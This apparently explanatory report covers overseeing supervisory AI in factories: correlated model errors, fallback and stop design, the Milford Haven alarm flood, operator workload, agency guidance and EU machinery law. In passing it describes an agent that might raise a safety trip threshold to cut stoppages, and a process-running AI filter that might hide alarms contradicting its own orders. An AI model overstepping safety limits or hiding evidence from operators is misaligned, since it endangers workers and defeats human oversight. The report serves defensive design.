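Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but buying from two companies doesn't guarantee that their models' errors will be independent. One Helm pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture. A factory that replaces both its AIs with more accurate ones may get fewer mistakes, but comparing the AIs' answers may miss a larger proportion of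 them.

The study used multiple-choice tests and ratings of job applicants, and some wrong options are simply more tempting than others. It also doesn't measure β, since it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) comes closer. It gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their successes and failures. For two models that each fail with probability p and have a correlation of r, the chance that both fail is

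p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each of two models fails on one problem in ten, both fail on 4.4 to 6.9% of problems, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, that is a β of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, far above the range for industrial hardware. The figures come from arithmetic questions, so they can't be used to set β for a factory, but they are a good reason not to take a value from a hardware checklist. The benchmark paper draws a more hopeful conclusion, that a second model can still catch some errors because the failures overlap only partly.

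Asking several models and taking a majority vote gives mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Voting worked better for software, where using three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

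*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that changing the model reduced shared failures somewhat, while changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. If a factory uses two copies of one model and tells one to plan and the other to criticise, the two may be much less independent than their roles suggest.

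Adding more models does not remove the errors that all of them make. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so an engineer who tested the models two at a time would have underestimated the risk of them all failing together. A gauge that measures the finished part can catch a mistake that every model makes, as long as the target it checks against is right.

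### What the remedies cost

A dissimilar backup directly addresses the coupling factor. Producing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as producing one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), although language models have made each version cheaper. Two different systems also need two sets of skills, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid dissimilar systems because they add complexity and make maintenance errors more likely.

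A short conventional program could back up a supervisory AI by sending each job to the machine with the shortest queue, much as the agents in Stuttgart did. Its schedules would probably be worse, but it wouldn't share the language model's misreadings. It would need its own copy of the order list on its own disk, because it would fail too if it relied on the same broken database. Maintaining one system at a time, and waiting a day before touching the other, costs even less.

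Each line could store its next shift's work orders, along with the drawings and programs it needs, and keep running if the centre stopped responding. Stored orders are useful only while the parts last, though. At 13,500 vehicles a day, half a day's reserve means parts for about 6,750 vehicles, which take up space and tie up money. Stored orders also go out of date, so a line might build a car that the customer cancelled an hour earlier.

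Local staff and machines with authority to continue can work as they would with kanban cards, with each process replacing what the next one takes instead of waiting for a central plan. They may build the wrong mix of products, and someone has to reconcile the records afterwards. Their authority also needs limits set in advance, such as finishing released jobs but not starting any new product. Midea hasn't published whether its machines can work this way without the factory brain.

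Manual operation needs the most practice. Staff can phone suppliers and release jobs from printed lists, but only if the lists are recent and people remember the procedure. Even then, the manual pace may be too slow for a whole plant. A drill takes production time, but it can reveal dependencies missing from the diagram, such as a label printer that needs the failed server.

A drill that only switches off the main system can miss a fault that would also disable the backup. Toyota's backup might have worked in such a drill on a day when both servers had enough disk space. Engineers therefore also need to rehearse shared faults, by filling the disk on a test system, sending both AIs the same false reading or blocking the cloud connection that both use.

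### When to stop, and when stopping is dangerous

When something seems wrong on an assembly line, stopping is often the right response. One pillar of Toyota's production system is jidoka: a machine stops itself when it detects something abnormal, or a worker stops the line by pulling a cord. A half-built car can wait on the line without harm, but a line that keeps running on doubtful orders may build hundreds of cars wrong. If two supervisory AIs disagree about a job, pausing it usually does little harm.

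A chemical reactor that produces its own heat can't wait like that. If the supervisory AI fails and the plant cuts all power, the cooling pumps and stirrer stop while the reaction continues, and the contents may overheat. Shutting off the feed and continuing to cool could be safer. Ventilation that removes flammable vapour also has to stay on after the process producing the vapour stops, and a gripper holding a heavy casting must not open when it loses power.

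Each machine therefore needs its own fallback for when the AI's instructions stop arriving, and the local controller has to carry it out without the AI. An oven might hold its last temperature for ten minutes and then cool at a controlled rate, while a conveyor might finish its current move and halt. The time limit for following the last instruction depends on how long that instruction remains safe, which for a reactor may be much shorter than the time needed to restart a server.

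## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion: what operators can and cannot oversee

On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after a thunderstorm had disrupted the plant. Operators were in the control room throughout and had screens, alarms and the power to shut the unit down. They did much the same job as people who oversee a supervisory AI, although the refinery had no AI. They had to notice on a screen that an automated system had gone wrong, work out why, and step in.

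### A column with its outlet shut

Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which does the first separation of the oil, and brief power losses disturbed the rest of the refinery. Staff shut down the crude unit but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

The liquid outlet valve on one of the cracker's columns had stuck shut, but the control system showed it open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in. Once the column was full, they could leave only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare, a tall burner for waste gas. A drum before the flare catches any liquid, but an earlier modification had reduced how fast the pumps could empty it. The drum overfilled, liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six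 people had minor injuries.

HSE's summary of the investigation, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes besides the valve. The company had maintained its equipment and instruments badly and modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The control room's graphics gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

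The valve had a silent fault, which operators couldn't have discovered from its symbol on the screen alone. Other readings could have exposed it. If 60 cubic metres of liquid an hour enter a column with 30 cubic metres of free space, and none leaves, the column will be full in half an hour, whatever the valve symbol shows. At Milford Haven, the operators had to work out this balance between inflow and outflow from separate screens while the alarms kept sounding. The investigators recommended overview screens that include such balances.

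### 275 alarms in under eleven minutes

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the control system presented 275 alarms to two operators, or one every 2.3 seconds. The alarm priorities didn't help them choose which to handle first, because engineers had classed 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms as high priority. Emerson, a maker of control systems, lists a typical target of about 5%.

EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2 now guide most work on alarm rates. Both appeared after the accident. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the main EEMUA benchmarks. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, uses both documents to define an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than an operator can deal with them.

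| Situation | Benchmark | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | On average, at most one alarm in ten minutes | Human Factors 101, from EEMUA 191 |
| After a major upset | Fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes | Human Factors 101, from EEMUA 191 |
| Start of a flood | For example, more than ten alarms in ten minutes | IChemE, from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA |
| End of a flood | Fewer than five alarms in ten minutes | IChemE, from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA |
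| Average for one operator | Target below 12 an hour; action needed above 18 | Emerson |
| Share of time in flood | Target below 1%; action needed above 5% | Emerson |

Milford Haven's rate was equivalent to 257 alarms in ten minutes. Even if the two operators had split them evenly, each would have faced about 13 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Other plants have also had high alarm rates, and for longer. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

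Averages can hide a flood of alarms. Emerson's table sets a daily target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator, and a day with 275 alarms in eleven minutes and none at any other time would meet it. A plant therefore also needs a ten-minute count, as does anyone who measures how many messages a supervisory AI sends to its operators.

False alarms take up operators' attention even when the total number of alarms is tolerable. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plants, reports that operators under a heavy alarm load have to work harder to judge which signals are valid and urgent, and that the uncertainty can add to their stress.

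### What automation leaves for people to do

Eleven years before the explosion, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators of automated plants end up in this position. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the rare, confusing cases. Automation also takes away the routine work through which the operator would have learned to handle those cases.

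Operators lose manual skill first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but after years of watching an automatic controller may overshoot and correct like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. A more immediate problem is that an operator who takes over suddenly has to act without a picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Someone running the process by hand builds up this picture, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it.

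Watching for trouble is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

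Her hardest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so, which is why she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

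She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she recommended that training teach general strategies, and she noted that the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'* by asking whether the field's usual solutions, such as training and procedures, can also worsen the problems they address.

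Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies and examples from plants and aircraft, so it gives no figure for how fast skills fade. The column at Yokkaichi is a good place to measure this. If its operators now seldom set the two valves by hand, the plant could time a manual takeover each year and see whether it takes longer.

### Experiments with people in charge of agents and robots

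*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) studied a similar problem to the stuck valve, but in software. In the experiment, 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they found varied a good deal between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed.

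More activity wouldn't necessarily have helped the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes their tests as generic checks, like an operator clicking through more screens instead of comparing the flow into a column with the flow out. A factory that wants better oversight could tell operators which comparison would show whether the AI's report is wrong, and display both numbers side by side.

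Small jobs are easier to oversee. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 software developers mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the work afterwards. Twelve of them worked for the same company, so the finding may not hold more widely. Later review also suits software better than factories, because a developer can usually undo a bad change, but a factory can't undo the damage to a ruined casting.

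*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wong and Seet showing that supervising more robots raises an operator's workload and can reduce their situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Greater automation may also encourage complacency. Another team cited in the survey used eye tracking and task behaviour to estimate whether an operator's awareness was high or low. The estimates were right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots, which is not reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when an operator needs help.

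Oversight has also worked well in some situations. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a field comparison by Robinson and colleagues between search-and-rescue robot teams with a human operator and fully autonomous ones. The operators helped, for instance, by redirecting robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain. They were all experts, so the result may not hold for someone who seldom intervenes.

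In military field exercises that Adams, Hamell and Walker reported in 2023, one commander directed a swarm of 100 drones and ground vehicles and completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. A swarm commander can give one order to a whole group, which is closer to directing a supervisory AI than to driving 100 robots individually.

A factory can also add people. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested software that assigns each of a nursing robot's failures to one of two operators, one remote and one beside the robot. The failures differed in urgency and in their physical and mental demands. In a study of 20 participants working in pairs, the software spread the recovery work between the two operators.

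Few of these experiments took place on a production line. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a 2026 review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, describes much of the literature on human-centred industry as still conceptual, with little work on how to build language models into it.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

Researchers estimate this number, called fan-out, from two times. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone control, names them activity time and interaction time. In one common version, a system runs unattended for a time U and then needs a person for a time I. The number one person can supervise is about

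N = U/I + 1

Suppose a robot cell runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While it runs, the operator can help ten other cells, so one operator can oversee an estimated 20/2 + 1 = 11 cells.

Eleven is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator has no free time, that the cells need help one after another, and that switching between them takes no time. If the operator needs one more minute to grasp what each cell was doing, an intervention takes three minutes and the estimate drops to between seven and eight. An unfamiliar fault may take far longer, as the half-hour that Bainbridge's operators spent preparing suggests.

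The estimate fails when a common cause makes faults happen at the same time, even if the average time between faults is unchanged. Suppose a network failure stops all 11 cells at once. The operator reaches the first immediately, the second after two minutes and the last after 20, so the average wait is ten minutes. If each cell holds hot material that spoils after five minutes, the operator reaches only three of them in time.

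Software can at least put the most urgent cell first. Fleet-DAgger, a method described in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, directs a person's attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. It also assumes that supervisors can switch instantly. It is safer for a plant to base its calculation on the largest number of systems that one fault could stop at the same time and how long each can wait.

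### Forty-three seconds for each approval

Approvals create a similar queue even when nothing has failed. Suppose 14 agents each make six requests an hour. The operator receives 84 requests an hour and has 43 seconds for each, if they do nothing else. That is 14 times EEMUA's average rate for alarms in steady running. Approving a routine job may take less thought than responding to an alarm, but approving a change to an oven's temperature could take more.

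Requests can wait a long time even when the operator has time to review them all. If requests arrive at random and each review takes exactly 30 seconds, the operator is busy 70% of the time and a request waits 35 seconds on average. At 40 seconds a review, the average wait rises to 280 seconds. At 45 seconds, an hour's requests take 63 minutes to review, so the queue keeps growing. The easiest way for an operator to catch up is to read less carefully.

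The agents could also ask less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent asks something it could have settled from material it already had, it may delay a question that only the person can answer. Whether an agent should ask depends partly on what the other agents need, so limiting each agent separately isn't enough.

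An agent's accuracy also does not show how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. At 84 decisions an hour, people would have to review about 33 for the first system and 25 for the second.

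### Approving, watching or handling exceptions

People can oversee a factory's AI in three ways. They can approve each action before it happens, watch the AI act and stop it if necessary, or handle only the exceptions the system passes to them.

| Form | Main advantage | How it fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Nothing happens without consent | Requests outrun careful review | Rare actions that are hard to undo |
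| Watching with power to stop | Work continues without waiting | Attention fades, or the stop comes too late | Slow processes that are safe to stop |
| Handling exceptions only | One person can cover many systems | A silent fault raises no exception | Frequent, reversible actions with independent checks |

Having operators approve each action keeps them involved, but an approval gate such as NVIDIA's can't make them read the evidence or think about the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the few decisions that justify the time, operators could enter their preferred setting before seeing the AI's.

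*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In the simulated factory with wooden blocks, even the simplest order took 18 calls to the machines, so a ten-step limit would bring in a person at least once for every order.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) states that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. Watching with power to stop depends on both abilities. The operators at Milford Haven could have shut down the cracker, but they would have had to give up production without clearly understanding what was happening in the plant. A rule agreed in advance makes that decision easier. It could, for example, require a shutdown if nobody can account within 15 minutes for the liquid entering a column.

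Having operators handle only the exceptions scales best, and alarms already work this way. But it also produces the conditions Bainbridge warned about, since the operator sees only the difficult cases and has little recent practice with the process. Regular periods of manual control would help, as would spot checks of the cases the AI handled alone, as with the cleared circuit boards.

Most factories will need a mixture of oversight levels. An agent might move parts between cells without approval, while a person monitors schedule changes and approves any restart after maintenance.

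### Letting an AI filter the alarms

An AI filter could group the alarms in a flood by cause and show the operator a short list. At Milford Haven, a good filter might have detected that liquid was entering the column and not leaving, and put that at the top of the list. Alarm rationalisation, in which engineers remove or downgrade unneeded alarms in advance, also shortens the list, but it can't adapt to a fault that nobody expected.

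In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested these kinds of help by adding them one at a time. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23 and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had no special support, the second had rationalised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had AI decision support as well. In the hardest of three scenarios, cooling failed amid an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair it, so the person in the control room had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down.

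Some of the behaviour recorded in the control system's logs helped predict whether a person would respond correctly. The measures tested included reaction time and how many procedures and screens the person opened. A plant could use such signs to send help before an operator loses control of the situation.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a related paper by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, reports that AI decision support can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But situation awareness tended to fall, perhaps because people relied too much on the system's guidance. That is a good trade while the guidance is right, but when it is wrong, operators know less about the plant than they would without the system. The 92 participants in the larger experiment were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so the experiment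 can't show how years of reliance affect an experienced operator.

An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose six of 275 alarms are essential, and the filter has a 95% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others. It would show all six about 74% of the time. An operator who has time to read only 100 of the 275, picked at random, would see all six in about one of every 500 alarm floods. But the filter's errors probably won't be independent. If it relies on a false signal that a valve is open, it may treat every alarm about the rising liquid as an instrument fault and hide them all.

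The danger is greater if the AI that filters the alarms also runs the process. If it has misread the state of a column, it may hide the alarms that contradict its own orders, and the operator will see no sign of trouble on the screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. So the filter should use a different model from the one running the process and, where possible, different sensors, and operators should be able to open the complete alarm list at any time.

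A filter that ranks and groups alarms is safer than one that deletes them. A small set of safety-critical alarms should bypass the filter and appear on a fixed panel. Engineers can test the filter by replaying recorded alarm floods, including some with false signals, such as a valve that reads as open when it is shut. They should measure whether operators find the cause of the alarms, as well as how many alarms the filter removes from view.

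The Milford Haven investigators recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. A separate high-level trip on the column, with its own sensor, could have stopped the feed even if both operators had missed all 275 alarms.

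## The 2025 guidance of nine security agencies on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

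CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. That audience includes a gas plant like Fadhili, but many factories that make brackets or furniture are outside it. Much of the advice still applies to those factories, because both kinds of site use PLCs, operator screens and safety systems.

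The advice rests on four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Staff need to know how models go wrong, for example through drift or invented answers, and to keep the skills for running the plant without them.
- **Consider whether AI suits the job.** Owners should first ask if an established technology would do. NSA (2025), in its summary, advises adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.
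- **Govern and test it.** Tests should start on separate equipment, continue on a more realistic system with real hardware, and reach the live plant last.
- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** People remain responsible for safety, and the plant needs a way to carry on when the AI fails.

### Which AI at which layer

The agencies sort uses of AI by the levels of the Purdue model, on which ISA-95 is based.

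| Level | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|
| 0: Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3: MES and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
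| 4 and 5: Business networks | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

In the uses the table lists at levels 2 and 3, AI only warns or recommends. No entry covers AI that assigns work to machines, as Midea's factory brain and NVIDIA's manager agent do, or a learned controller that sets valves. The table describes typical and potential uses, so the agencies don't necessarily oppose those it omits, but they offer little specific advice on AI that gives orders.

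CISA and its partners are firmer about safety. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because the models can invent plausible answers. They don't extend this to every learned model, since their table includes small models that help a PLC maintain a safe state. They also don't define a safety decision. Opening a relief valve clearly is one, but a change of line speed is harder to classify.

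### Data out, requests in

An AI needs data from the plant, but the connection that supplies it can also give an attacker a way in. The agencies therefore prefer that the control network push data out to the AI, "without persistent access into the OT network". They recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that logs what passes through.

This works well for an AI that advises. A maintenance model can read vibration data on a separate network and list the pumps that need attention. Both of the agencies' worked examples are of this kind, and in one the AI is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead.

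A supervisory AI also has to send instructions back to the control network. It can leave a request in the staging area, such as "line 3, 52 cartons a minute". A short conventional program inside the control network collects the request, checks it against fixed limits and passes only the number to the PLC. The AI then has no direct connection to the PLC, and an attacker who takes over the AI can set only speeds within those limits. The checking program has to be well protected because every request passes through it.

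### Human oversight and bypassing a failed AI

CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. A plant can put passive AI's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. Problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies advise limiting how much it controls without a person in the loop. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

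Operators also need to know how many false alarms the AI raises for each real fault. Suppose a model checks 200 motors, one of which is failing. If it flags that motor and 5% of the healthy ones, the operator receives about 11 warnings, ten of them false. The agencies recommend training staff to check such warnings by other means, including their own senses.

The agencies say the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They want plants to set thresholds in advance for when to switch, but they give no figures, which would depend on the process. They also want the safety and incident plans to explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI.

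Bypassing an AI can affect other systems that use its output. For example, a maintenance scheduler that reads the AI's forecasts would keep using old ones after the AI is switched off. The agencies therefore recommend an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on it. For AI built into purchased equipment, the contract should give the operator control over switching it off.

### Triton and the separate safety network

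In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to take over critical safety systems at a petrochemical company in the Middle East, according to MIT Technology Review's *Security experts fear an industrial hack in the Middle East could hit*. The attack involved no AI. It risked an explosion at the plant, which was in Saudi Arabia, according to Segal (2020) in *Cyber Week in Review*. A later US indictment describes the site as a refinery and alleges that the attack twice triggered emergency shutdowns, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

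Two emergency shutdowns are expensive, but running a plant with its protection disabled is far more dangerous. A plant's accident rate can be estimated by multiplying how often it needs its protection by how often that protection fails. This estimate is valid only if whatever upsets the process can't also disable the protection, so it is useless if someone can do both.

A supervisory AI with access to both sides would create the same problem, even without an attacker. In August 2026, after an incident with an AI agent, ASD's ACSC (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user intended. An agent told to reduce stoppages could do so by raising the temperature at which the safety system shuts down an oven. Triton showed that software can reach the safety controllers of a working plant, but it was a deliberate attack, so it isn't evidence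 of how often an AI would take such a shortcut.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that five US government bodies published in April, addresses this kind of access. Under zero trust, no user or device is trusted merely for being on the network. The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder in one can't compromise the other. It also covers data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. With a diode, the safety system could report its status to a supervisory AI, but the AI couldn't send anything back through it.

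The same guide recommends requiring a second proof of identity, which is often physical access, before anyone changes the logic of a critical system. For example, if someone must turn a key on the cabinet before the safety program can be changed, remote software can't make the change alone unless staff have left the key turned.

### An orchestrator that sets line speeds

In a hypothetical factory, an orchestrator is allowed to change the speed of a packing line. The line normally runs at 50 cartons a minute, and the PLC accepts speeds from 40 to 60. A light curtain protects the workers by stopping the machine when a hand breaks its beam.

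The curtain has to be far enough from the moving parts for the machine to stop before a hand reaches them. If a hand moves at two metres a second and the machine takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.4 metres away, before any extra margin. If speeding the machine up to 60 cartons a minute raises its stopping time to 0.3 seconds, the minimum distance becomes 0.6 metres, and a curtain half a metre away no longer protects workers.

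So a change of speed can be a safety decision, even though it looks like a production one. The factory can avoid leaving that decision to a language model by placing the curtain at a distance that is safe for the highest speed and having the safety system enforce that maximum. The orchestrator then chooses only among speeds that engineers have already found safe.

| Task | What the factory would do |
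|---|---|
| Separate | Give the orchestrator no account on the safety network and no way to reset a safety stop, switch off the curtain or raise the maximum speed. In the PLC, let it write only the speed setpoint. |
| Log | Record each request with its time, the readings behind it, the model version and the PLC's response, under an identity that only the orchestrator uses. |
| Approve | Require a person's consent for speeds below 45 or above 55, for a restart after a safety stop, and for any change to the limits, the model or its instructions. |
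| Rehearse | Cut off the orchestrator during production, send the PLC a forbidden speed, feed the orchestrator a false carton count, and run the line by hand. |

The separate identity in the log comes from the December guidance, and the permission to write a single value comes from CISA's zero-trust guide. Between 45 and 55, the orchestrator acts alone, so the operator doesn't have to approve every small correction. This fits the advice to limit active control, though a stricter reading might require a person to approve each change.

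The zero-trust guide recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review every change to a control system, with a full backup before and after. If a supplier updated its language model every few weeks, reviewers would soon be unable to keep up. The factory could keep using one tested version and move to a new one only during planned maintenance.

The rehearsals should show how long the line can run without the orchestrator. The PLC might hold the last speed for five minutes and then drop to 45. If cartons pile up at the next machine during those five minutes, the limit is too long. The zero-trust guide recommends testing cyber incident plans at least once a year, and the factory could rehearse losing the orchestrator at the same time.

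### Agents that give orders to other agents

Suppose the factory has ten packing lines, each with its own agent, and the orchestrator directs those agents. The December guidance covers AI agents in general but has no rules for this arrangement. A log kept in the way it recommends would show that the agent on line 3 raised the speed, but might not show that the orchestrator told it to. The zero-trust guide doesn't discuss AI, so it has no rules for this arrangement either, although its limits on individual PLC values would apply to any agent.

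The closest official advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which six of the same agencies issued in May. It recommends giving agents separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. Agents may not change their own permissions, and any authority one agent delegates to another should expire and leave a record of who granted it. The designers or operators, rather than the agents, decide when an action needs human approval.

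In the packing factory, the orchestrator could let the agent on line 3 change the line's speed until two o'clock, when an order ends. The record would show that the shift manager had authorised the orchestrator and that the orchestrator had authorised the agent. The permission would lapse at two o'clock even if nobody remembered to revoke it.

Some of the advice needs adapting for machinery. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. Stopping is sensible on a packing line, but a reactor may need cooling while the agent waits. They also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so this offers less protection than it would if the agents erred independently.

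The bigger obstacle is that the six agencies wrote the May guide for IT environments and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out an agent that changes the speed of machinery near people. The guide refers readers to the December guidance for AI governance in OT, but that guidance has no rules on delegation. A factory that wants to use an orchestrator therefore has to combine the documents itself, without official advice on how.

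### How many lines for one AI?

None of the three documents limits how many systems one AI may direct. A factory could work out a limit from how much damage it can tolerate. For example, if the orchestrator chooses a speed at which the glue doesn't set, and staff take 30 minutes to notice, each line running at about 50 cartons a minute produces 1,500 bad cartons, and ten lines produce 15,000.

If the factory can repack only 3,000, either one orchestrator should direct no more than two lines or staff must find the fault within six minutes. Splitting the lines between two orchestrators might not reduce the damage if both use the same model and data.

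Changing the speed on one line first would waste fewer cartons. The orchestrator sets the new speed on that line and waits for an inspection of the glued cartons before changing the other nine. If the inspection finds the fault within 30 minutes, the factory loses at most about 1,500 cartons. However, a rush order may have to wait half an hour before all ten lines speed up.

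## European machinery and AI law

The nine agencies' guidance is voluntary, but two laws bind companies that build or sell AI-directed machinery in the European Union. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets safety requirements for machines, whatever controls them. The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026 an amending law, the Omnibus, changed how the two laws interact, so many earlier descriptions are out of date.

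### Limits on machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation covers whole production lines as well as single machines. If several machines work together as one, the group counts as machinery, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machines interact. The assessment may therefore have to include a supervisory AI that coordinates a robot, a press and a conveyor.

Extra rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot arm may learn a quicker path to a bin, but only within its safety fence. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software performs safety functions, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a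 year. These records may be used only to prove that the machine meets the rules when a national authority asks for them.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Its recitals mention machines that can learn to perform new actions, a description that fits a controller that keeps learning in the plant. A controller that engineers train on a simulator and then freeze might fall outside the term. An LLM agent with a fixed model and a growing memory is harder to classify, because its behaviour can change even though the model doesn't.

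Other rules apply to all control systems, regardless of how they work. Errors in the system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could cause them. The machine must not start unexpectedly when its network connection fails or returns. A manufacturer whose robots depend on a central dispatcher must therefore design them to handle lost contact with it.

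### In the Machinery Regulation, a supervisor is a person

The Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless carts. It defines a supervisor as a person responsible for watching over these machines. The "supervisory function" is the remote link through which the supervisor receives information and gives a few orders. A fleet agent that sends carts from job to job is supervisory AI, but it can't replace the human supervisor.

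The supervisor may use the link only to start the cart, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must be possible only while the supervisor can see the cart's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the cart's protective devices are working. The cart must still perform its own safety functions, so if a supervisor starts it without noticing someone in front, its sensors should prevent a collision.

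Under the Machinery Regulation, a cart that needs a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. A network failure that cuts off the supervisor should therefore stop the carts. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of each machine's operation and position, but the Regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

### When an outside body must assess the product

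Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the riskiest categories need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. These categories include self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. They also include machinery with such systems built in, though the outside assessment covers only those systems. For example, an AI that keeps learning to detect people and stops the robot needs this assessment, but using AI to plan the robot's route does not by itself require it.

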